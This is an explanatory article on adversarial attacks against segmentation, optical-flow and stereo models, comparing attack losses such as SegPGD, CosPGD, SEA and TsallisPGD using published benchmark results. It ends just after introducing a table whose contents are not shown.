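# Adversarial robustness of dense prediction models without adversarial training

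## What is a dense prediction model, and what counts as an attack on it?

A dense prediction model is a neural network that makes a prediction for every pixel of an image. Given a street photograph, an image classifier outputs a single label, such as "street", while a dense prediction model outputs a map of the same size, which may show the type of object at each pixel, its distance or its motion. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous driving and laparoscopic surgery among the uses of such maps, so errors in them can be dangerous.

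These models share a weakness that researchers first described in image classifiers. A small, deliberately computed change to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice, can make the output badly wrong. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the procedure that computes it is called an adversarial attack. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. This takes a lot of computation and is not part of ordinary training, so it matters how well a network resists attacks without it.

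### The tasks and their metrics

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, pedestrian or sky. The network computes a score for every class at each pixel and picks the class with the highest score. Optical flow takes two successive video frames and gives each pixel a two-component vector describing how far and in what direction that point appears to move. Stereo disparity takes two pictures shot side by side at the same moment and gives each pixel one number, the offset between a point in the left picture and the matching point in the right one. Near objects shift more than far ones, so depth can be calculated from disparity. Depth estimation outputs the distance itself, often from a single photograph. Image restoration outputs a corrected colour for each pixel of a blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged picture.

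Segmentation is thus classification repeated across the image, and its simplest metric is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. The usual metric, however, is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a class $s$,

$$\text{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s},$$

where $TP_s$ counts the pixels of class $s$ that the model labels correctly, $FP_s$ the pixels that it wrongly assigns to $s$, and $FN_s$ the pixels of $s$ that it misses. The mIoU is the average over classes.

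If a model labels every pixel as road in an image with 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, its pixel accuracy is 90%. For road, the overlap between prediction and truth is 90 pixels and the union is 100, so the IoU is 90%. For pedestrian, the overlap is zero, so the IoU is 0%. The mIoU is the mean of the two, 45%, which better reflects the model's failure to detect the pedestrian. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019), most segmentation datasets have unbalanced classes, and IoU is more informative than pixel accuracy because it takes false alarms into account. In this example, the false alarms are the 10 pedestrian pixels labelled as road, which lower the IoU of road.

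The mIoU also understates some errors. Evaluators normally compute it from the pooled pixels of the whole test set, so large objects dominate the count within each class. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* that this pooling can hide attacks on small objects, and they recommend also computing the mIoU for each image and averaging the results. Losing fine outlines barely lowers the score either. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016), the true label maps of a standard dataset still scored 96.4% mIoU after being shrunk by a factor of eight and enlarged again.

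For optical flow and disparity the common metric is the end-point error,

$$\text{EPE}(f,g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_i-g_i\rVert_2,$$

the distance between the predicted vector $f_i$ and a reference vector $g_i$, averaged over $N$ pixels. If the true motion at a pixel is 3 pixels to the right and the model predicts 4 pixels downwards, the error there is 5 pixels. With disparity the distance is simply the difference of two numbers.

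End-point error measures the quality of a predicted flow field against the ground truth. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, instead measure robustness as the distance between a model's predictions with and without the attack. One of their reasons is that a perturbed pair of frames has, strictly speaking, a different true flow, which is unknown. Their measure needs a quality score beside it, because a model that outputs the same flow field for every input would be perfectly robust but useless.

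### The attacker's problem

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the attack on a segmentation model as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\,y_a\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

Here $x$ is the image, with $n$ colour values, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f(x+\delta)_a$ is the model's output at pixel $a$, and $y_a$ is the correct output at that pixel. The loss $L$ is a smooth measure of error that replaces the metric, because pixel accuracy changes in jumps and gives an attacker no gradient. The last condition ensures that $x+\delta$ is a valid image. With a suitable $L$, the same formula works for flow, disparity, depth and restoration.

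The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An 8-bit image stores each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks commonly receive these values divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Halmosi and colleagues describe this budget as general practice. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models, reports that attacks of this size make almost all of them fail completely. Croce and colleagues use budgets as low as 0.25/255 for an ordinarily trained model. Rounding to whole 8-bit values would erase such a small perturbation, so the attacker has to change the network's numerical input directly.

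The ℓ∞ norm in the formula is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In a grey image of 100 pixels, a shift of 8 steps at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 8 × √100 = 80 steps. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 80 could make that shift, or could change one pixel by 80 steps and leave the other 99 alone. The same 8-step shift in an image of 10,000 pixels has a length of 800, so readers need the image size to interpret an ℓ2 budget. Schmalfuss and colleagues rescale their budget so that 0.01 means an average distortion of 1% of the colour range.

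*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can do harm because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the sum can grow by about 23,500 times $m$, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

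A complete description of an attack, called a threat model, also states what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and researchers use this setting to approximate the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. Transfer attacks often work because networks with different designs tend to fail on the same inputs, but they are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested an adversarially trained classifier on small photographs. Its accuracy was 46% under the strongest white-box attack they ran and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

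Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern optimised over many images. The attacker can prepare it in advance, but it has a weaker effect on any given image. An untargeted attack increases the error in whatever way is easiest, while a targeted attack steers the output towards a chosen result, such as a segmentation map that labels every pixel as sky or a flow field of zeros, which makes a moving scene appear still.

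### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest white-box attack:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Training a model involves computing how the loss depends on the weights $\theta$ and adjusting them. FGSM holds the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute how the loss depends on each colour value of the image. It keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, $y$ becomes the desired output and the plus sign becomes a minus. The step is optimal if the loss is linear in the image and approximate otherwise. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible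 perturbation.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the image to the allowed region. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original; under the ℓ2 norm, it scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to that length. A further clip keeps the values in the valid colour range. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, $\varepsilon$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 108 after four iterations. A fifth takes it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the sign later changes because other pixels have changed, the value can move back down, which cannot happen in FGSM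 because it takes only one step.

For a dense prediction model, *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) writes $L$ as the sum of the losses at all pixels. A plain sum is a doubtful objective for an attacker who wants to change thousands of predictions together, and several later attacks replace it.

There is no proof that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were nearly the same each time, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images. A model's score under any attack is an upper limit on its worst-case score, because a better attack could lower the measured score.

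### Success as a matter of degree

A classifier gives an image one label, so an attack on that image either succeeds or fails, and the evaluator counts the successes. Segmentation has no natural threshold for success, because an attack may change a tenth of the labels or all of them, and the harm also depends on which labels change. In the 100-pixel example, an attacker who starts from a perfect prediction and flips only the 10 pedestrian pixels leaves pixel accuracy at 90%. Researchers can set a threshold and look for the smallest perturbation that reaches it. Halmosi and colleagues include attacks that do this, with the threshold at 99% of pixel labels wrong. More often, researchers limit the perturbation to a fixed budget and report how much accuracy or mIoU remains.

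In optical flow and image restoration, there is no clear point at which even a single pixel's prediction fails, because it was already slightly off before the attack. *CosPGD* notes that such tasks have "no absolute measure of correctness". Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore define a strong flow attack by the damage it does within a given bound. Robustness in dense prediction models is thus a matter of degree, and a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies the metric, the norm, the budget and the attack.

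### Adversarial training and the alternatives

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. At each step the training program takes a batch of images, runs an attack such as PGD against the network as it currently stands, and updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct answers. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

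The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep the average loss over the data low even under the worst perturbations in that set.

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Croce and colleagues note that training with a $k$-step attack takes $k+1$ times as much computation, so five steps multiply it by six. Segmentation models can also need longer training than usual. With two attack steps and an ordinary backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), one of their models had almost no robustness after 50 passes through the data and became robust only when trained for 300.

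How much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked images, depends heavily on the recipe. Halmosi and colleagues compared versions of PSPNet, a segmentation network, on the PASCAL VOC dataset of everyday photographs. Training on adversarial images alone lowered clean pixel accuracy from 91.9% to 79.3% and clean mIoU from 68.9% to 24.3%. Using clean images for half of each batch preserved most of the accuracy but left the models with practically no robustness. Croce and colleagues did much better with a newer network and a backbone that had already gone through adversarial training as a classifier. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.7%, and the model kept 71.7% accuracy and 34.6% mIoU under attack at 8/255. These results are a useful benchmark, although Halmosi and colleagues later found models from this group vulnerable on small objects.

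Robustness without adversarial training would avoid these drawbacks. It could also be the only option for a group that must use existing weights. Agnihotri and colleagues, for example, ran *DispBench* on published stereo models because they lacked the resources to train new ones. The min-max formula covers only the perturbations in $\Delta$, so a design whose robustness didn't depend on training against those perturbations might protect against others too.

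Without adversarial training, a defender can still change the network's design, including its backbone, its size, or how it enlarges coarse features to full resolution. A defender can also combine several networks, in the hope that no single perturbation misleads them all, but Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging models did not significantly reduce a classifier's vulnerability. A third approach is to process the image at test time, for example by filtering out noise before the image reaches the network. Croce and colleagues note that the developers of two such filters for segmentation tested them only against attacks with limited budgets, and that stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers. A defence can also score well because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker even though harmful perturbations still exist.

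## How does an iterative attack change thousands of pixel predictions at once?

A segmentation model assigns 250,000 labels to a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels, and it predicts all of them from the same colour values. Each step of PGD can therefore change many predictions at once by adjusting all the colour values together to raise the total loss. But one change to a colour value may weaken the correct label at one pixel and strengthen it at another. The direction of the change then depends on how much each pixel contributes to the gradient, and the attacks that researchers have designed for segmentation since 2022 differ mainly in how they set those contributions.

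### Why summed cross-entropy is a weak objective

At each pixel a segmentation model computes a raw score, or logit, $u_k$ for every class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. Models learn by lowering this loss. Raising it was the obvious objective for an attacker, and early attacks on segmentation models simply added it up over all pixels.

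PGD on the cross-entropy loss works well against an image classifier because the attack is over once the single label flips. Against a segmentation model, it has to continue after the first labels flip, while the cross-entropy of pixels that are already wrong can still grow without limit.

In a two-pixel image, a model with two classes might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 at pixel A and 0.01 at pixel B, so its prediction is right at A and already wrong at B. Lowering the probability at A to 0.49 would flip its label but add only 0.61 to the total loss. Lowering the probability at B to 0.0001 would add 4.6 without changing either label.

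The gradient has the same bias. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $-(1-p_y)$, which has a size of 0.1 at A and 0.99 at B. For a model with $K$ classes, Croce and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to all the logits of a pixel satisfies

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\ \le\ \lVert\nabla_u L\rVert_2^2\ \le\ (1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y).$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so the most confidently wrong pixels have the most influence on the next step.

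Now suppose that raising one colour value lowers the correct logit at A by one unit and raises the correct logit at B by one unit. The total loss changes at a rate of 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89. PGD uses only the sign of this rate, so it lowers the colour value, which makes the correct prediction at A harder to flip. Raising the value would have been better for the attack, because it would have brought A closer to flipping. B would have stayed wrong for some time, since its correct logit is 4.6 units below the other one.

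In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran PGD against an adversarially trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC and observed this imbalance, with misclassified pixels making up most of the total loss. A rising loss is therefore poor evidence that an attack is making progress, so they tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead.

Plain PGD can still succeed if it runs for long enough, because the small contributions of the correct pixels accumulate. An evaluator who stops early will overestimate the model's robustness. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early work with such attacks created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem with a published defence. After 100 attack iterations, the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet fell to nearly zero on Cityscapes, a dataset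 of street scenes.

### Separating right pixels from wrong ones

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, sorts the pixels at every iteration into a set $P^T$ that the model currently labels correctly and a set $P^F$ that it labels wrongly. The two sets have different weights in the loss:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

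Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, $L_j$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $j$, and $t$ is the current iteration out of $T$. At the first iteration, $\lambda$ is 0, so pixel A has a weight of 1 and pixel B a weight of 0, and the attack moves the disputed colour value in the right direction. In a 100-iteration attack, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 at iteration 51 and 0.505 and 0.495 at the last iteration, when the attack is almost plain PGD again.

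The loss gradually returns weight to the wrong pixels because, if it ignored them throughout, later steps could make them right again. Gu and colleagues report that keeping $\lambda$ at 0 did not work well, and fixed values between 0 and 0.5 did not reliably help either. A logarithmic and an exponential schedule with the same endpoints did about as well as the linear one, so the shape of the schedule seems to matter little. However, the original bias comes back as the wrong pixels regain weight. If A and B still had their initial probabilities at the last iteration, B would contribute 0.49 to the gradient and A only 0.05.

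Croce and colleagues nevertheless kept the wrong pixels out for the whole attack. Their masked cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{MCE}}=\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j u_j=y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the model labels the pixel correctly and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant, this is SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, the very setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the danger that pixels will flip back and forth. Yet in their tests on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 object classes, masked cross-entropy achieved the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of 18 comparisons, with its largest leads at large budgets. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because SegPGD used PGD with a fixed step size and Croce and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser.

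A second masked loss is designed to lower the mIoU. Because the mIoU pools the pixels of all test images, an attacker cannot optimise it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on it. Leaving false positives out of the denominator of the IoU cannot make the fraction smaller, so the IoU of class $s$ is at most $TP_s/N_s$, the model's accuracy on the $N_s$ pixels that truly belong to the class. Averaged over classes, this bound is a sum of contributions from separate images, so the attacker can lower it image by image. The resulting loss, balanced masked cross-entropy, divides each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training set. If road pixels are nine times as common as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel counts nine times as much. Lowering an upper bound does not guarantee an equal fall in the mIoU, but this loss gave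 the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

The first version of the same work, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, included another masked loss, which works on the logits directly:

$$L_{\text{Mask-Sph}}=-\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j u_j=y\big]\cdot\frac{u_y}{\lVert u\rVert_2}.$$

Maximising this loss lowers the correct logit relative to the length of the whole logit vector. Dividing by this length puts pixels with large and small logits on the same scale. The loss also avoids the softmax, which can sometimes weaken an attack. Against an adversarially trained model, it was the weakest of six losses at a budget of 4/255, where it left 90.4% of pixels correct. But at 16/255 it was the strongest and left 8.4% correct, compared with 12.9% for masked cross-entropy.

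### Weighting pixels by confidence

A split into right and wrong treats a pixel with a probability of 0.51 for the correct class like one with 0.99, although the first is much easier to flip. CosPGD, by Agnihotri and colleagues, replaces the split with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities and the label vector $e_y$, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class:

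$$L=\sum_i \cos(p_i,e_{y_i})\,L_i,\qquad \cos(p,e_y)=\frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert_2}.$$

The weight is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99, for pixel A and about 0.01 for pixel B. With these weights held fixed during the step, A contributes 0.099 to the gradient and B contributes 0.010, so the colour value moves in the right direction. No schedule is necessary, because a misclassified pixel's weight rises again if its prediction moves back towards the correct class.

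Agnihotri and colleagues also argue that CosPGD's continuous weight makes the optimisation steadier. In SegPGD, a pixel's weight jumps whenever its label flips. They prove that in CosPGD, a pixel's weight changes by at most a constant times the change in the model's output. In a 100-iteration attack on DeepLabV3, another segmentation network, the difference between successive gradients grew under SegPGD but stayed stable under CosPGD. The gradient also changed direction less often under CosPGD.

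The main comparison used DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. After 100 iterations, the mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0 under CosPGD. In one example image, PGD and SegPGD changed most of the predicted labels to a class that was present in the image, so the region of that class was still labelled correctly. The mIoU that remains under these two attacks can come from such regions. CosPGD changed the label of that region to a third class.

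All three attacks had ruined the segmentation by then, and a gap of a few points at such a large budget reflects the attacks' efficiency more than the model. The choice of attack matters more with few iterations. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD, but less robust from five iterations onwards. Under CosPGD, it already looked less robust after three.

CosPGD also extends to regression, which has no correctly and incorrectly classified pixels for SegPGD to separate. For optical flow, Agnihotri and colleagues apply the softmax to the predicted and reference vectors and take the cosine between the results. A targeted attack weights each pixel's loss by one minus this cosine and steps to reduce the loss, so the pixels furthest from the target should count most. With this weight, CosPGD brought the predictions of the flow network RAFT closer to a target of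 zero motion than PGD did.

However, this weight is a crude measure of flow error. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two components, so it gives one half for each component whether the predicted motion is zero or 10 pixels right and 10 down. In an attack that aims for zero motion, the formula would give the second prediction a weight of 0, although it is 14 pixels from the target. When there is a single output per pixel, as in stereo disparity, the softmax always equals 1. The weight is then uninformative, and an implementation has to normalise the output in some other way.

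Croce and colleagues obtained a continuous weighting for segmentation from the loss itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average. With the predicted probabilities as one distribution and the label vector as the other, it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{JS}}=\log 2+\tfrac12\big[p_y\log p_y-(1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\big].$$

The loss is 0 when $p_y$ is 1 and rises to log 2, about 0.69, when $p_y$ reaches 0, so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its gradient on the correct logit has the size

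$$\tfrac12\,p_y(1-p_y)\,\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y},$$

which vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 0. Pixel A contributes 0.034 and pixel B contributes 0.023, so the colour value moves the right way, though narrowly. At a probability of 0.0001 the contribution drops to about 0.0005. The same property would be a defect in training, where a confidently wrong prediction is the one that most needs correcting. Croce and colleagues tried their attack losses in adversarial training as well and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

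In the example, the misclassified pixel keeps much more influence under the Jensen-Shannon loss than under CosPGD, and none under a mask. Croce and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on the perturbation budget. With a large budget, the attack pushes wrong pixels far past the point where the label changes, so they rarely flip back and a mask can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many wrong pixels stay close to that point, and the loss has to keep them wrong while changing the others. Their results fit this conjecture. On an adversarially trained UPerNet, a newer segmentation network, the Jensen-Shannon loss reduced pixel accuracy to 88.7% at 4/255, compared with 89.2% for masked cross-entropy. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy was clearly stronger, reducing accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 38.6% for the Jensen-Shannon loss.

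### Step sizes, shrinking budgets and smallest perturbations

PGD also needs a step size large enough to make progress within the available iterations but small enough not to overshoot. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020 for attacks on classifiers, adapts the step size during the run based on whether the loss is still improving. Masked losses complicate this because the masked total can drop whenever a pixel's prediction flips, even though the flip is a success for the attack. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

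In the first version of their work, Croce and colleagues tested how much the optimiser contributes by running the SegPGD and CosPGD losses for 100 iterations against an adversarially trained model, once with PGD and once with APGD. APGD's adaptive steps helped most at large budgets. At 16/255, APGD lowered the remaining pixel accuracy from 26.2% to 20.7% for the SegPGD loss and from 38.0% to 34.0% for the CosPGD loss. At 8/255, the gain was less than half a point for both losses, and APGD left a higher mIoU than PGD under the SegPGD loss, at 41.3% instead of 39.4%.

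APGD can still get stuck. Croce and colleagues saw this with every loss they tried. A larger budget eventually brought accuracy down to zero, which showed that the gradients were still useful. They therefore begin with too large a budget and shrink it. Out of 300 iterations, the first 90 use a budget of 2ε, the next 90 use 1.5ε and the last 120 use ε. With ε at 8/255, the three budgets are 16, 12 and 8 steps of the 8-bit scale. If a colour value ends the first stage 15 steps above its original, the attack moves it back to 12 steps above before the second stage, and to at most 8 before the third, so the final image stays within the original budget. In almost every case this schedule beat both 300 iterations at a constant budget and three fresh starts of 100 iterations each, most clearly at ε = 12/255.

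Minimum-perturbation attacks set a target error rate rather than a perturbation budget, then search for the smallest perturbation that reaches it. ALMAProx, which Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed published in 2023, searches for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ∞ norm that makes the model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. It uses proximal splitting, a family of methods that handle the smooth part of an objective with gradient steps and a non-smooth part, such as the ℓ∞ norm, with a separate operation. Because the attack records the size of the perturbation it finds for each image, an evaluator can calculate the share of images that withstand it at any budget without running a new attack.

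Croce and colleagues compared the two approaches by ALMAProx's own criterion on 160 images from PASCAL VOC. They counted an image as robust at a given budget if the attack could not make 99% of its pixels wrong. The attacks performed similarly against an ordinarily trained UPerNet. Against the adversarially trained version, ALMAProx with 500 iterations left 77% of the images robust at 32/255, while masked cross-entropy with 300 iterations of APGD left none. A large minimum perturbation may therefore mean only that the search failed to find a smaller one. The 99% threshold also hides partial damage, since an image with 98% of its pixels wrong still counts as robust.

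### Combining attacks in SEA

Different losses succeed on different images and at different budgets, so Croce and colleagues combine several in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). The current version runs APGD with the shrinking budget three times, for 300 iterations each, once with masked cross-entropy, once with balanced masked cross-entropy and once with the Jensen-Shannon loss. The evaluator then keeps the worst result for each image.

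For pixel accuracy, the selection simply keeps the lowest accuracy for each image. Suppose one attack leaves 10% of the pixels correct in a first image and 40% in a second, and another attack leaves 30% and 20%. Each attack alone gives an average of 25%, but the lower numbers, 10% and 20%, average 15%. This is a fair measure of the worst case because a real attacker could also try both attacks on each image and keep the more damaging one.

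For mIoU, the best perturbation for one image depends on the choices for the others, because all images contribute to the same pooled counts for each class. The PASCAL VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so three attacks give 3^1,449 possible selections, and SEA uses a greedy search instead of trying them all. It starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole set, then goes through the images in random order, swapping in one of the other two perturbations whenever that lowers the total mIoU. The search stops when a full round brings no improvement, typically after 5 to 10 rounds. It is fast because it only updates counts that are already computed, but it finds a local optimum, so another selection of the same perturbations may give a lower mIoU.

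On the adversarially trained UPerNet at 8/255, the best single loss reduced pixel accuracy to 73.9%, and SEA reduced it to 71.7%. The lowest mIoU from a single loss was 38.4%, compared with 34.6% from SEA. SEA's largest lead over earlier attacks was on the same model at 12/255, where it left accuracy 28.5 points lower than CosPGD did and 17.2 points lower than SegPGD did. SEA used 900 iterations in total and the other attacks used 300 each, so the comparison does not match compute. Longer runs would probably not have closed the gap between SEA and its component losses, since raising the iterations for each loss from 300 to 500 lowered SEA's scores by only about 0.1 points.

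The name SEA refers to two different procedures, so published numbers should be compared with care. The first version, described by Croce and colleagues in 2023, used four losses: masked cross-entropy, SegPGD's weighted cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon loss and the masked spherical loss. It chose the perturbation with the lowest accuracy for each image and computed mIoU from the same perturbations. The current version drops the SegPGD and spherical losses, adds the balanced loss and optimises the selection for mIoU separately. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained UPerNet has 71.2% accuracy and 37.0% mIoU under the first version, and 71.7% and 34.6% under the current one. The current version is therefore a stronger attack on mIoU at this budget and a very slightly weaker one on accuracy.

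Both versions use only gradient-based white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking.

### TsallisPGD and the ranking of the attacks

The choice between these losses is a choice about which level of confidence to attack. Matyasko and colleagues turned that level into an adjustable number. Their attack, TsallisPGD, uses the Tsallis cross-entropy,

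$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1. For any $q$ below 1 the loss cannot exceed $1/(1-q)$. At $q=0$ it is simply $1-p_y$, the total probability of the wrong classes.

Differentiating $L_q$ with respect to $p_y$ gives $-p_y^{-q}$, and the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy is $-1/p_y$. The first is the second multiplied by $p_y^{1-q}$, so the Tsallis loss is equivalent to giving each pixel's cross-entropy gradient that weight. The gradient on the correct logit then has the size $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. The first factor suppresses pixels that are already wrong, and the second suppresses pixels that are so confidently right that they barely respond. To find the peak between them, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

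$$\frac{1-q}{p_y}-\frac{1}{1-p_y}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_y^{*}=\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

A lower $q$ moves the peak towards confident, correct pixels. Applied to pixels A and B, the formula gives these values:

| $q$ | Probability at the peak | Contribution of A (0.9) | Contribution of B (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.0099 |
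| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.990 |

A hardly changes from row to row, while B goes from practically nothing to ten times A's contribution.

Matyasko and colleagues first tried fixed values of $q$ between −3 and 1 on three adversarially trained models. The best value changed with the dataset, the model, the budget and the metric. On Cityscapes at a budget of 0.25/255, for instance, $q=-2$ gave the lowest accuracy and $q=0$ the lowest mIoU. In every setting, using SEA's selection method to take the worst result over several values gave a stronger attack than any single value did, which suggests that different values flip different pixels.

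TsallisPGD therefore changes $q$ during the attack. Of six linear schedules, a sweep from −2 to 1 had the best average rank on validation images, and all later tests used it unchanged. The attack begins almost as if it masked out the pixels that are already wrong. The value of $q$ reaches 0 after two thirds of the iterations and 1 at the end, where the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD also moves from ignoring the wrong pixels to treating all pixels nearly alike, but TsallisPGD additionally treats pixels that are still right differently depending on how confident the model is in them.

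The final test compared six losses in 21 settings, which combined three datasets, ordinarily and adversarially trained models, and several budgets. Every attack used 300 iterations of APGD, one random start and the shrinking budget, so differences in the results come from the losses, not the optimiser. The table gives each attack's average rank, where 1 would mean it was the strongest in every setting.

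| Attack | Rank by pixel accuracy | Rank by mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |

Plain cross-entropy came last by a wide margin, even with the better optimiser. TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings by accuracy and in 13 by mIoU, but its lead over the next attack was often less than a point. On ordinarily trained models, masked cross-entropy sometimes matched or beat it.

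It is less certain which of the older attacks is stronger. Matyasko and colleagues place CosPGD well ahead of SegPGD, as its designers did. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, CosPGD was weaker, leaving more accuracy than SegPGD in all 18 comparisons. For an adversarially trained UPerNet on PASCAL VOC at 12/255, the two groups report 34.6% and 56.6% remaining accuracy under nominally the same attack. Croce and colleagues had no published code to work from, so they wrote their own version. They describe computing CosPGD's weight with a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately, whereas the original paper specifies a softmax. The stated optimisers also differ, and neither group isolated the cause of the gap. Accuracy reported under CosPGD can therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

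The ranking also leaves out SEA and its balanced loss for mIoU. For the UPerNet at 12/255, Croce and colleagues report 28.1% accuracy and 5.5% mIoU under SEA, while Matyasko and colleagues report 30.7% and 9.7% under TsallisPGD. SEA needs three times as many iterations. TsallisPGD is the strongest single attack in the comparison, but on these figures an evaluator with enough compute should still run several losses and keep the worst result for each image.

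## How much does an ordinarily trained segmentation model keep under attack?

An ordinarily trained segmentation model loses almost all its accuracy when an attacker can change every colour value by one step on the 8-bit scale, and it loses most of its accuracy under much smaller changes. The clearest figures come from Matyasko and colleagues, who ran six attacks for 300 iterations each against a PSPNet trained only on clean images. The table compares plain cross-entropy with TsallisPGD, the attack with the best average rank. All values are percentages.

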